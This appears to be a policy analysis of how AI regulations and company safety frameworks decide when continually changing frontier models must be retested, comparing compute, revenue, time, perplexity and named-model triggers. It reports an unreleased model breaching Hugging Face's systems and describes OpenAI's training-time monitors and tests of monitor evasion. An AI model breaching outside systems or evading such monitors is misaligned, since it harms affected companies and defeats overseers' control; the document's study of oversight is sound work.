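They compare AI companies with banks. A drug doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve one product at a time. A bank's failure in one process can make a previously safe product risky overnight, which is why much financial regulation applies to the institution. AI developers are more like banks because they keep changing their products after release. Some of their risks also don't come from any single model. A rival could steal a valuable training method, an employee could sabotage safety systems, or hundreds of small models could together cause harm that none could cause alone.

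### What each trigger misses

Compute thresholds have practical advantages that a better definition of danger would probably lack. Bullock and colleagues point out that training compute is a single number that a developer can measure, and estimate before training starts. It also tends to rise with capability. A law that applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities would apply too late, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that it would give companies a reason not to look for such abilities.

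A model threshold can also cover a company that has a powerful model but little revenue. The American laws reserve their strongest duties for large developers. New York originally defined these as developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the amendment replaced this definition with the $500 million revenue test. A well-funded laboratory that trained the world's most capable model but sold nothing would therefore no longer count as a large developer. It would still be a frontier developer because of its model's compute, but it would not have to publish a framework or report on internal use.

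A revenue test also responds slowly. A company whose annual revenue first passes $500 million in 2027 becomes a large developer in January 2028. If AI research sped up sharply in early 2027, most of that acceleration could happen before the company's additional duties began. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test would respond sooner because it includes planned spending.

Companies could try to escape an entity-based law by dividing their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts could handle this with methods they already use in banking and labour law, especially since so few companies are involved. The three state laws already add affiliates' revenue together. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that, if dangerous capabilities become cheap, small companies and individuals could build harmful systems without ever reaching a spending threshold. They admit that they have no very good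 answer for developers behind the frontier. California's legislature likewise acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that further legislation may then be necessary.

An entity-based law also leaves some problems of definition. A developer that improves its systems a little every day still has to decide when the changes add up to a large gain. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that measuring new capabilities would remain difficult, but they would rather have regulators work on that than on where one model ends and the next begins. The regular disclosures they propose would at least be due on fixed dates, whatever the company decided about its updates.

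As a given capability takes less compute to reach, compute thresholds weaken too, and possibly faster. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a developer could match this year's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP next year. The new model would be far below the American threshold and only just at the European one. Lowering the thresholds would cover it again, along with many models that are no longer close to the frontier.

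The existing state laws are already a compromise, since one model's training compute brings a company under the law, but many of the duties then apply to the company. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such a design a sensible intermediate step. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the state's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It must consider whether companies can tell before training that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can check. Training compute does well on the first criterion but poorly on the second. For example, Epoch AI's two estimates of GPT-4.5's training compute fall on opposite sides of California's threshold.

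## When should a model that keeps changing be tested again?

American state laws now require large developers to have safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities they look for, such as helping people make biological weapons, and the protections each ability would require. Anthropic and OpenAI both published frameworks in 2023, before these laws existed. A thorough assessment takes weeks, so developers can't repeat it for every checkpoint, and a framework has to specify what triggers the next assessment.

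Companies have used five triggers for retesting a model: a public release, growth in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) by a set multiple, the passage of time, a sign of a new capability, and use inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) combines several of them. OpenAI divides its rules between its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out its own approach to severe risks, and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it meets Californian and EU requirements.

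| Trigger | Example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | OpenAI evaluates covered models before deploying them | Models that only staff use |
| Multiple of effective compute | Anthropic used a fourfold rise until February 2026 | Gains from post-training |
| Elapsed time | Anthropic reports on its models every three to six months | Fast progress between reports |
| Sign of new capability | OpenAI tightened its rules for Astra before release | Abilities that nobody looks for |
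| Internal deployment | Anthropic publishes an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses much greater risks | The first weeks of use |

### Release and internal use

Release is the easiest trigger for retesting to apply, because it has a date and the developer has to settle on a version anyway. But it comes late, because a model can pose risks before then. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers released models and "in some cases" models that only its staff use, where the risk is that a model gets around human oversight.

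In August 2026 OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). A test due at release could not have prevented the breach. A test due at internal deployment might also have come too late, since a model can do damage while its developer is still training or evaluating it. OpenAI's response focused on those stages. It paused work in its research clusters that let frontier models run code or reach the internet, then checked each workload before restarting it.

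Anthropic's rule requires its regular reports to include an internal model if the company decides that the model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies automatically. Between regular reports, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis, counted from its decision about the risk rather than from the day staff first use the model. If Anthropic makes that decision 20 days after first use, the analysis may not appear until day 50. The next regular report must also review whether the decision to use the model internally was reasonable, but by then the model may have been in use for months.

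Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, models with "High" capability need safeguards before deployment, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objected that the framework said little about how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate protections for research, internal deployment and release, with alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment.

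### Four times what?

A rule that requires a new test after a set increase in compute can apply before release and doesn't depend on a model's name. Anthropic's 2023 policy, as quoted in the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required a test "after every 4x jump in effective compute, including if this occurs mid-training". The rule works only if the company measures the jump from the right model.

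Suppose each update multiplies effective compute by 1.8, and the developer has fully tested the version before the first update. The table compares two ways of applying a fourfold trigger.

| Update | Multiple of the last tested model | Multiple of the previous update | Multiple of the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 5.8: test | 1.8 | 5.8 |
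| 4 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10.5 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 18.9 |
| 6 | 5.8: test | 1.8 | 34 |

If the developer measures growth in effective compute from the last tested model, it has to test every third update. If it measures from the previous update instead, it never has to test again, and after six updates it would be using a model with 34 times the effective compute of the only version it had tested, without having broken its rule.

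Even with the right baseline, the developer tests the model at 5.8 times the baseline's effective compute instead of 4 times, because it checks only when an update is finished. The 2023 policy closed this gap by including checks "mid-training". If effective compute grew at a steady percentage rate, the test would be due about a third of the way through the third update.

The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* called for a full assessment when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to have had such an assessment, which is a safer baseline than the previous version. A model met this definition if its effective compute had risen fourfold or if it had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic used calendar time for these improvements because it had no good way to measure their effect.

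Reinforcement learning can change a model a great deal in less than six months. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o1-preview in four months, apparently using the same base model. If an Anthropic model had improved this way, its pre-trained base would have shown almost no rise in effective compute, and six months would not have passed. It would then have received a full assessment only if the company's Responsible Scaling Officer had ordered one, which the officer could do at any time. Limits based on how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, can also miss this kind of improvement.

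A fourfold interval may also be too wide. *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* notes that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute. Something else could therefore change the risks within a threefold increase. The 2023 draft of OpenAI's framework asked for tests at least every twofold increase, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. In the example above, that would mean a test at every second update.

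Anthropic's current policy uses no compute multiple, but requires the company to publish a separate analysis when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. Releasing an update doesn't by itself change this baseline, but publishing a risk analysis can, even if it appears only in a system card, the document that accompanies a new model. If every small update came with a brief analysis, each would be only slightly more capable than the one before, and none would trigger the separate, deeper analysis, though the public would still have the brief ones.

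A company can avoid a moving baseline by comparing every new model with the same earlier one. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Anthropic (2026) says it did so because tests were becoming less able to rule out that a model could automate a junior researcher's work. With a fixed baseline, small improvements can add up to trigger a report even if none would alone. But eventually every new model will clearly exceed the baseline, so every release will require a report.

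### Reports on a schedule

Anthropic's 2023 policy also required tests every three months, to catch improvements from fine-tuning and better tools. The company completed one round three days late. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had forced its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised the new wording, under which Anthropic would "routinely" check whether an assessment was due, and called for a plain commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

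How much a model can change between scheduled tests depends on the pace of progress.

| Time since the last assessment | Growth if capability doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 64-fold |
| 7 months | 3.4-fold | 128-fold |

A testing schedule that is cautious at today's pace could be reckless if AI research accelerates. Requiring a new test whenever capability rises by a set multiple adjusts for this automatically. A fourfold rise takes eight months if capability doubles every four months, but two months if it doubles every month. However, someone has to measure the rise, and the tests may stop working just when models improve fastest. METR's time-horizon estimates, for example, are already unreliable above 16 hours. A fixed date doesn't depend on measuring capability, so it makes a good backstop.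 Requiring a test at whichever comes first, as Anthropic did in 2023, covers more cases than either trigger alone.

In February 2026 Anthropic moved from assessing single models to publishing periodic Risk Reports, which cover all its public models and its riskiest internal ones together. The first report came out that month. Anthropic's policy now requires one every three to six months, and the reports "will not be published with each new model release", though system cards still accompany releases. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models as a group, so it doesn't have to decide whether two versions a few weeks apart are different models.

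Each report describes the company as of a "coverage date" up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July 2026 so that staff wouldn't have to add very recent changes at short notice. Just before a new report appears, the previous one can therefore describe models from seven months earlier (the last row of the table). The separate analyses of much more capable models are supposed to fill this gap, but they depend on Anthropic noticing that a model is much more capable.

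OpenAI's governance framework still has the company evaluate covered models before deployment, and does not replace this with a regular report on everything it runs. In its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the AI policy research centre GovAI hopes that other companies will adopt Risk Reports because they make risks more visible, but notes that the reports rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose about itself. Anthropic must arrange an outside review if its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the board, asks for one. It must also arrange one if a report covers a model that has crossed the policy's threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out important information.

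That threshold still depends on counting generations. It is met if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and progress seems likely to accelerate further. One baseline for this doubling is the fastest extended progress Anthropic saw before AI contributed much to research, and a footnote defines "extended" as "Over at least three model generations".

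The footnote gives no length for a generation. Three generations could span about eight months (Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet) or nearly two years (Claude 2, 3 and 4). A short window is more likely to cover an unusually fast period, which raises the baseline and makes a doubling harder to reach. METR found that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. That is so close to a doubling that the choice of window might soon decide whether the company has crossed its own threshold.

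### When the model outruns the test

Under the May 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to finish testing and decide what to do within about a month of a trigger. If an assessment takes six weeks and capability doubles every month, the model in use at the end is about 2.8 times as capable as the one the testers examined. If capability doubles every four months, it is only about 30 percent more capable.

The simplest remedy is to keep using the tested version until the assessment is over. Customers would get improvements six weeks late, which a company could probably tolerate. Holding back its own researchers in the same way would slow the company more, because it would add six weeks to each round of self-improvement. People worried about an intelligence explosion might welcome that delay.

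A company can also require a safety margin. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for tests with a buffer that would let a model's effective compute grow sixfold before the model reached a dangerous level. If the company tests at every fourfold rise, the buffer has to cover that rise and any growth during the next test. If effective compute doubles every four months and the test takes six weeks, the total growth is 5.2-fold, which is within the buffer. If it doubles every month, effective compute can grow 11-fold before the results are in, and the buffer is far too small.

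Anthropic dropped the numerical buffer in 2024 because its methods couldn't predict a larger model's performance that precisely. Its later policy asked staff for informal forecasts of how much test results would improve before the next round of testing. It also let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training of a model that was barely below a threshold until stronger protections were ready. Such a limit keeps the model from improving far beyond what was tested, and it doesn't require the company to predict anything.

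### Acting on a warning sign

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra shows how a company can respond before it finishes a full assessment. On 7 August 2026, before Astra's release, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

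At that stage OpenAI said only that it could not rule the capability out, but this was enough for it to tighten the rules for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company began to monitor all use of Astra with tools, in addition to training and evaluation, and required its strictest security for work involving the model. On 1 September, more than three weeks after the stricter rules took effect, OpenAI concluded from further tests that Astra did meet the Critical threshold.

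Treating "we can't rule it out" as a yes greatly reduces the harm from slow testing, but it also makes false alarms more likely. A company under commercial pressure may also be tempted to find reasons why a sign doesn't count. Most importantly, the trigger works only for abilities that someone is already looking for. OpenAI had defined its cybersecurity thresholds years before Astra and was testing against them. But its governance framework describes its methods for assessing harmful manipulation as early-stage, so a new manipulation ability could more easily go unnoticed.

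### Europe's reports and forecasts

The EU AI Office's voluntary *Code of Practice* (2025) combines most of these triggers. A company that signs it must complete a Model Report before putting a systemic-risk model on the European market, and must then keep the report up to date. The report sets out the model's risks and what the company has done about them. One report can cover several models if the assessment of one makes no sense without the others. Signatories must also update a model's technical documentation for new versions and keep the old documentation for ten years. If a problem appears later, regulators can use these records to trace which version people were using.

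artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains when the assessment itself has to be repeated. Before release, a company justifies why it considers the risks acceptable and states the conditions on which this depends. It must repeat the full assessment if those conditions are about to stop holding, or if the way people use the model or build it into other systems changes substantially. Between full assessments, it runs lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points that it chooses in advance. These can depend on time, training compute, stages of development, the number of people with access, or the tools and computing power the model has available.

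Suppose a company judges a model safe because it can't carry out a cyberattack lasting more than an hour. If better memory software then lets the same weights work for ten hours, that reason no longer holds, even though nobody has trained the model further. A rule that requires new tests after a set amount of additional training compute would miss this change, and so would one that requires them only for new models. The company could instead retest whenever its reason for judging the model safe no longer holds, but this depends on stating the reason clearly enough to tell when that happens.

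Companies that sign must also divide each risk into measurable tiers, including at least one that their models have not reached. They must estimate when their models will pass the highest tier reached so far, and give their assumptions and the basis for the estimate, such as forecasting methods or a survey of experts. The forecast gives a date for a capability, so the company doesn't need to guess which version will reach it.

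A company can use such a forecast to schedule its next thorough test, but the forecast can go out of date quickly. If the next tier requires eight times the current capability and capability doubles every four months, the model gets there in a year. If the doubling time drops to one month just after the company makes the forecast, the model gets there in three months. The Code requires a review of the framework at least once a year, and earlier if the company has reason to think it no longer works, but in this example only an early review would come in time.

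Fast progress can also use up a framework's tiers. OpenAI's governance framework has three tiers for cyberattacks, and the top one closely matches the Critical level that Astra reached. If OpenAI places Astra in that tier, it would seem to need a fourth to satisfy the Code, and there would be little experience for forecasting when a model will reach it.

### Repeatable tests and moving models

One objection is that testers need models that don't change. METR gives each model about eight attempts at every task. If the weights changed between attempts, the result would be an average over several models, and no one could test any of them again. Outside researchers couldn't confirm a finding, and a developer couldn't tell whether a new safeguard had worked or the model had changed for some other reason.

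This is a strong reason to test fixed checkpoints, but it doesn't require the developer to stop training. Testers can examine a saved copy for six weeks while newer versions appear. Their result stays true of that copy and can be repeated at any time. They become less confident that it describes the current model, but can recover some of that confidence by running a short, identical set of tests on each new checkpoint. A large change in the scores would trigger another full assessment. OpenAI adopted quick, automated evaluations in 2025 for this reason, noting that reasoning methods let it improve models more often and "sometimes without major new training runs".

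Frequent testing produces more false alarms. Suppose the short test wrongly signals a large change 5 percent of the time, and a developer produces a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor does. If the errors are independent, there will be a false alarm about every four days. The developer could demand stronger evidence before acting, but would then be slower to notice real changes. As in the fourfold example, the developer also needs to compare each checkpoint with the last fully tested one, because a slow drift would never look large between one checkpoint and the next.

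### Testing during training

After the events of August 2026, OpenAI moved part of its safety work from finished models to the training process. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence from smaller runs. It now requires evidence that a model behaves as intended "throughout all of training".

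OpenAI's new monitoring system examines every token a model produces in the training and evaluation runs it covers, and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. The system uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

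Continuous monitoring works without version numbers because it follows the model as it changes, but it can't replace occasional thorough tests. Monitoring detects only what a model does, while a capability test is meant to measure what the model could do if someone asked. A model that could design a dangerous virus may show no sign of it while it trains on programming tasks.

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". The long-term aim is a safety case, the kind of detailed, evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear power. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure. A colleague from outside the team that wrote the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training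 team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically.

A safety case can also stop being valid when the model hasn't changed. If someone discovers a security flaw in the training environment, OpenAI's guidelines call for a plan to pause every affected run. The trigger is then a failure in the argument for safety, much as in the European Code.

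The people who can veto a training run work for the company doing the training, so outside checks are important. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company to evaluate its safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. OpenAI described its training guidelines as early and was still putting them into practice in September.

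A rule about continuing a training run also needs a definition of a run. If reinforcement learning never stops, there is no natural moment to renew the safety case. The company would have to choose one, and Anthropic's original rule would still work. Under that rule, the company would renew the safety case after a fixed rise in measured capability since the last full assessment or after three months, whichever comes first.

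## What could forecasts and rules count instead of generations?

A rule that requires a new safety case after a set rise in capability works only if someone can measure the rise. Model names don't show how large the rise is, and no single alternative can replace them for every purpose forecasters and lawmakers have used them for.

| Alternative | What it measures | Who can observe it | How it fails |
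|---|---|---|---|
| Generation time | The length of one turn of the self-improvement loop | The developer | Leaves out how much each turn gains |
| Research automation | How much AI research AI does | The developer, and outsiders it lets in | Activity can rise without faster progress |
| Gap in months | How far one group of models trails another | Anyone with public test scores | A month means more when progress is fast |
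| Perplexity | How well a pre-trained model predicts text | The developer | Misses gains from later training |
| Named model | Whether a system matches a known one | Anyone who can run both | Results can be mixed, and the known model can change or disappear |

### Generation times

Ord calls generation time "a neglected parameter", because singular growth is impossible unless generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. Falling doubling times can't show whether generation time is shrinking this way, so forecasters would need developers to report it directly.

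A report would consist mostly of dates. Suppose a developer's staff start using model A for research on 1 March. It helps them find a better pre-training recipe, and a run using the recipe lasts from 1 June to 1 September. Staff start using the result, model B, on 15 September, so one turn of the loop has taken 198 days. If another company counts from 1 June, when the recipe is ready, it will report 106 days for the same work, so developers would have to agree on a definition. One measure that would be fairly easy to check is the time from the first research use of one model to the first research use of a model it helped build.

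Companies would need to report a separate time for each kind of loop. A company that reported only its scaffold loop could claim a generation time of seconds, and one that reported only pre-training could hide a fast reinforcement learning loop. Companies would also need to report how much each pass through a loop improves the system, since a short loop that improves little is no cause for alarm.

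Outsiders can't see these dates, and developers may regard their training schedules as trade secrets. But an auditor could confirm the dates from computer logs without judging how capable any model is. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes a proposal by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing internal model before using it for AI research. The same logs would help enforce this wait. Ord also mentions limits on how much capability may rise each month, which would be harder to enforce because someone would have to measure capability.

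### How much of the research AI does

Measures of how much AI research is automated might give earlier warning of a possible acceleration than test scores, because they track its cause. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three sets of figures: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions, and how the company divides its computing power. The first set is the most direct evidence about the loop of AI training AI. According to an Anthropic figure that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 26 percent of research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026.

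A share like this is only an indirect measure of research speed. Suppose AI does its share *s* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their old pace, one task after another. Research then runs 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast as it did without AI. Raising the share from 1 to 26 percent makes research about a third faster, but raising it from 90 to 95 percent doubles its speed. Real gains could be smaller, because people have to check the AI's work, or larger, because AI can run experiments that people wouldn't have had time for.

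OpenAI measures activity instead. Li and colleagues report that by mid-August 2026 its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Staff were also running more experiments and giving agents more complex tasks. Li and colleagues warn that these figures don't measure effective research labour, which their equations require. OpenAI's report says that growth in computing power makes the agents' effect hard to isolate, and that people still direct the work and delay parts of it.

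Running time can also move in the wrong direction. If a new model finishes the same jobs in half the time and staff give it no extra work, the figure falls from 3.1 to 1.55 even though the AI is better. If agents get stuck and keep trying, the figure rises. A forecaster could still learn something from a steep rise over several months, especially if the number of completed experiments rose too. But they shouldn't treat 3.1 as a fourfold increase in the research workforce.

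Nearly all these data come from the companies. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would check safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures like these. Their checks would make the numbers more trustworthy, but companies could still define "AI-led" work differently.

### Gaps stated in months

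Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually trail the best closed ones. A forecaster can measure the gap in months by finding when a closed model first reached today's best open-weight score. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka used Artificial Analysis scores to estimate that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, trailed by about three months, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, by about six. Epoch AI had estimated in October that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. The estimates don't conflict, because a model can be closer to the frontier in general ability than in one demanding skill.

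This measure needs no agreed unit of capability, and anyone can calculate it from public scores. If a closed model can suddenly break into well-defended networks, a six-month gap means defenders have roughly six months before anyone can download something similar, provided the gap holds.

But months are a poor measure of how much better the leading models are. A three-month gap is a 1.7-fold lead if capability doubles every four months, and an eightfold lead if it doubles every month. These estimates also leave out unreleased models. Kimi K3.1 Pro would be about five months behind the best unreleased models if those are about two months ahead of the best public ones, as Anthropic's recently were.

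### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. For each word, the tester records the probability the model gave to the word that came next.

| Actual next word | Model A's probability | Model B's probability |
|---|---|---|
| is | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| boiling | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| again | 1/8 | 1/2 |
| **Perplexity** | **4** | **2** |

A's three probabilities multiply to 1/64, and the cube root of 64 is 4. On average, A was as unsure as someone choosing between four equally likely words, while B was choosing between two. For *N* words with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, the formula is

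perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Developers usually report its natural logarithm, which is the same thing as pre-training loss. Here that is 1.39 for A and 0.69 for B.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposes this as a measure that all developers could share. He argues that most AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from one simpler process, training a predictor on a huge amount of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the company's figures. The last two columns below are calculated from these figures, assuming natural logarithms.

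| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 50–51% |

Models that differ only slightly on this measure can differ very greatly in what they can do, and nobody has a formula that connects the measure to capability. OpenAI's expectation about the last row is a judgement based on its earlier models.

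Perplexity allows forecasts without version numbers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data, with the bend in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 takes less than five months at the recent pace, but 2.7 years at the earlier one. A forecaster's date for the next row of the table depends almost entirely on whether the new pace lasts.

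The bend itself might be partly an artefact, because OpenAI tests its models on a small set of its own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reports that Ord has this concern, though the blog's author doubts it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* found that the choice between code, web text and other material made little difference for open-weight models, which is some reassurance about OpenAI's curve.

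Perplexity is harder to compare between companies because each developer splits text differently into tokens, the units a model reads. Suppose A's developer splits the three words above into six tokens, and the model still gives the whole text a probability of 1/64. The sixth root of 64 is 2, so A's perplexity falls from 4 to 2 although its predictions haven't improved. Averaging over characters instead of tokens solves this problem. The companies would also need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

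### Limits based on perplexity, and Kaplan's reply

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) summarises their two principles in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

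Kaplan replied four days later. He uses loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, and wants developers to share the data, but he doesn't think loss alone can serve as a limit. His main evidence is that some models have nearly equal losses but very different abilities. A limit of 0.88, for example, would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scores higher on Anthropic's index. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates roughly the least it can do, but not the most.

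OpenAI's history supports him. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, barely differ in perplexity. A forecaster who relied on perplexity would have seen almost no progress in those years, although the time horizon METR measures grew 25-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5 alone.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. For 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, he predicted scores on Epoch AI's index from each model's release date and the perplexity of its base model. At a fixed perplexity, scores still rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half the progress (35 to 75 percent) would have continued under a cap. Ivanov doubts that the result applies directly to closed models. Under a real cap, developers would also move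 staff and chips to post-training, which could increase that share. Kaplan similarly worries that they would train smaller base models and then push them harder with reinforcement learning that may be less safe.

A developer could also cheat. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a very capable model that assigns zero probability to any text containing the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite, so it passes every limit. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle to tell whether an unusual tokenizer or a new training objective was a trick or ordinary research.

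Larsen and colleagues worry more about progress that developers save up. Suppose a cap lasts a year, and in that time researchers find ways to train an equally good model with a tenth of the compute. When the cap ends, or one company breaks it, the next large run can use the whole tenfold gain at once, so a limit meant to make progress gradual could end in an unusually large step. Rivals could also steal the unused methods. Even so, Larsen and colleagues favour the proposal if a reasonable third party oversees it, because the delay is valuable and developers could improve the standard later. They would also prefer to limit progress in pre-training methods.

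According to Faisal, Kaplan suggests three measures in place of a single cap on loss: a capability score taken after all training, such as Epoch AI's index; tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors; and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures cover much more of what matters but lack the simplicity that made perplexity attractive. Anthropic's version of the index and Epoch AI's gave different results for Claude Mythos Preview, so a limit would have to specify which version counted. Kaplan also wants auditors inside the companies, since outsiders can't test models they have no access to.

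### A named model as the yardstick

Some rules use a model's name to describe a level of capability. In October 2026 OpenAI said it monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Such a rule doesn't need a universal unit of capability. OpenAI's staff have tested Astra at length and know what it can do, so they have a concrete idea of the danger they want to guard against.

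To apply the rule, the company still has to define Astra as one saved set of weights with specific tools and a set amount of computing time, since changing any of these can change its scores. It also has to decide how to treat mixed results. Suppose Astra scores 85 on a cybersecurity test and 80 on a biology test, and a new model scores 90 and 70. The new model is at least as capable as Astra if one better result is enough, but not if it has to match Astra on both tests or on their average. For a safety rule, one better result is the sensible standard, because someone planning a cyberattack doesn't need a model that is good at biology.

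The rule is also hard to time, because a reinforcement learning run may begin with a model weaker than Astra and produce a stronger one ten days later. If OpenAI waited for the final test results, it would miss the period the rule is meant to cover, so it has to predict the outcome, test during the run, or monitor any run that could plausibly reach Astra's level. Monitoring too many runs wastes computing power, but missing a dangerous one could do far more harm.

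A capability yardstick has one advantage over a compute threshold. When developers learn to match Astra with a tenth of the compute, the new model falls below a compute threshold, but a rule covering any model as capable as Astra still applies to it. The rule therefore covers more and more models, until it covers nearly everything the company trains. That may be fine for automated monitoring. For a more expensive duty, such as the strictest security, the company would face pressure to choose a newer, more capable model as the yardstick, and it should have to explain why the old level of danger no longer matters.

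The comparison can also become impossible, because developers withdraw old models, as OpenAI did with the original GPT-3, and new tests won't come with scores for them. If next year's software lets Astra's weights do twice as much, a safety rule should keep the bar at what Astra could do in 2026 rather than raise it. That requires OpenAI to keep the original weights, software and test results together.

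### What version names do well

Many tasks require identifying a specific version of a model, which a dated measure of capability can't do. An auditor has to say which system the audit covered. Someone reporting an incident to New York within 72 hours has to identify the model involved, so that engineers can reproduce the fault and find out who else uses the same weights. Researchers repeating an experiment need the original model, or they can't tell whether a different result comes from chance or from an update.

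After a theft, investigators have to establish what the thief took. "A system with a time horizon of 12 hours" could describe several models from different companies, while a version name points to particular files, the people who had access to them, and the safety tests the model had passed.

A public name identifies a model precisely only if it refers to a single set of weights. "GPT-4o" covered at least six in its first year, so a report that GPT-4o had flattered a user would have been of limited help without a date. A more precise identifier is a hash, a short code that software calculates from the weights and that changes if even one weight changes. Two people with the same hash almost certainly have the same model. But one further step of training produces a completely different hash, so a hash alone can't show that a thief's modified copy came from the original.

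### A record that keeps both

A developer could keep a register with an entry for every checkpoint it uses or deploys, and separately measure its best system on fixed dates. An entry for an imaginary model might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier | Hash of the weights, beginning c7e1 |
| Parent | Checkpoint beginning a52f |
| Training since the parent | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of reinforcement learning |
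| Weights frozen | 4 March 2027 |
| First used by staff | 5 March 2027 |
| Tools and instructions | Version 212 |
| Public name | None until 20 April 2027, then "Model 5.1" |

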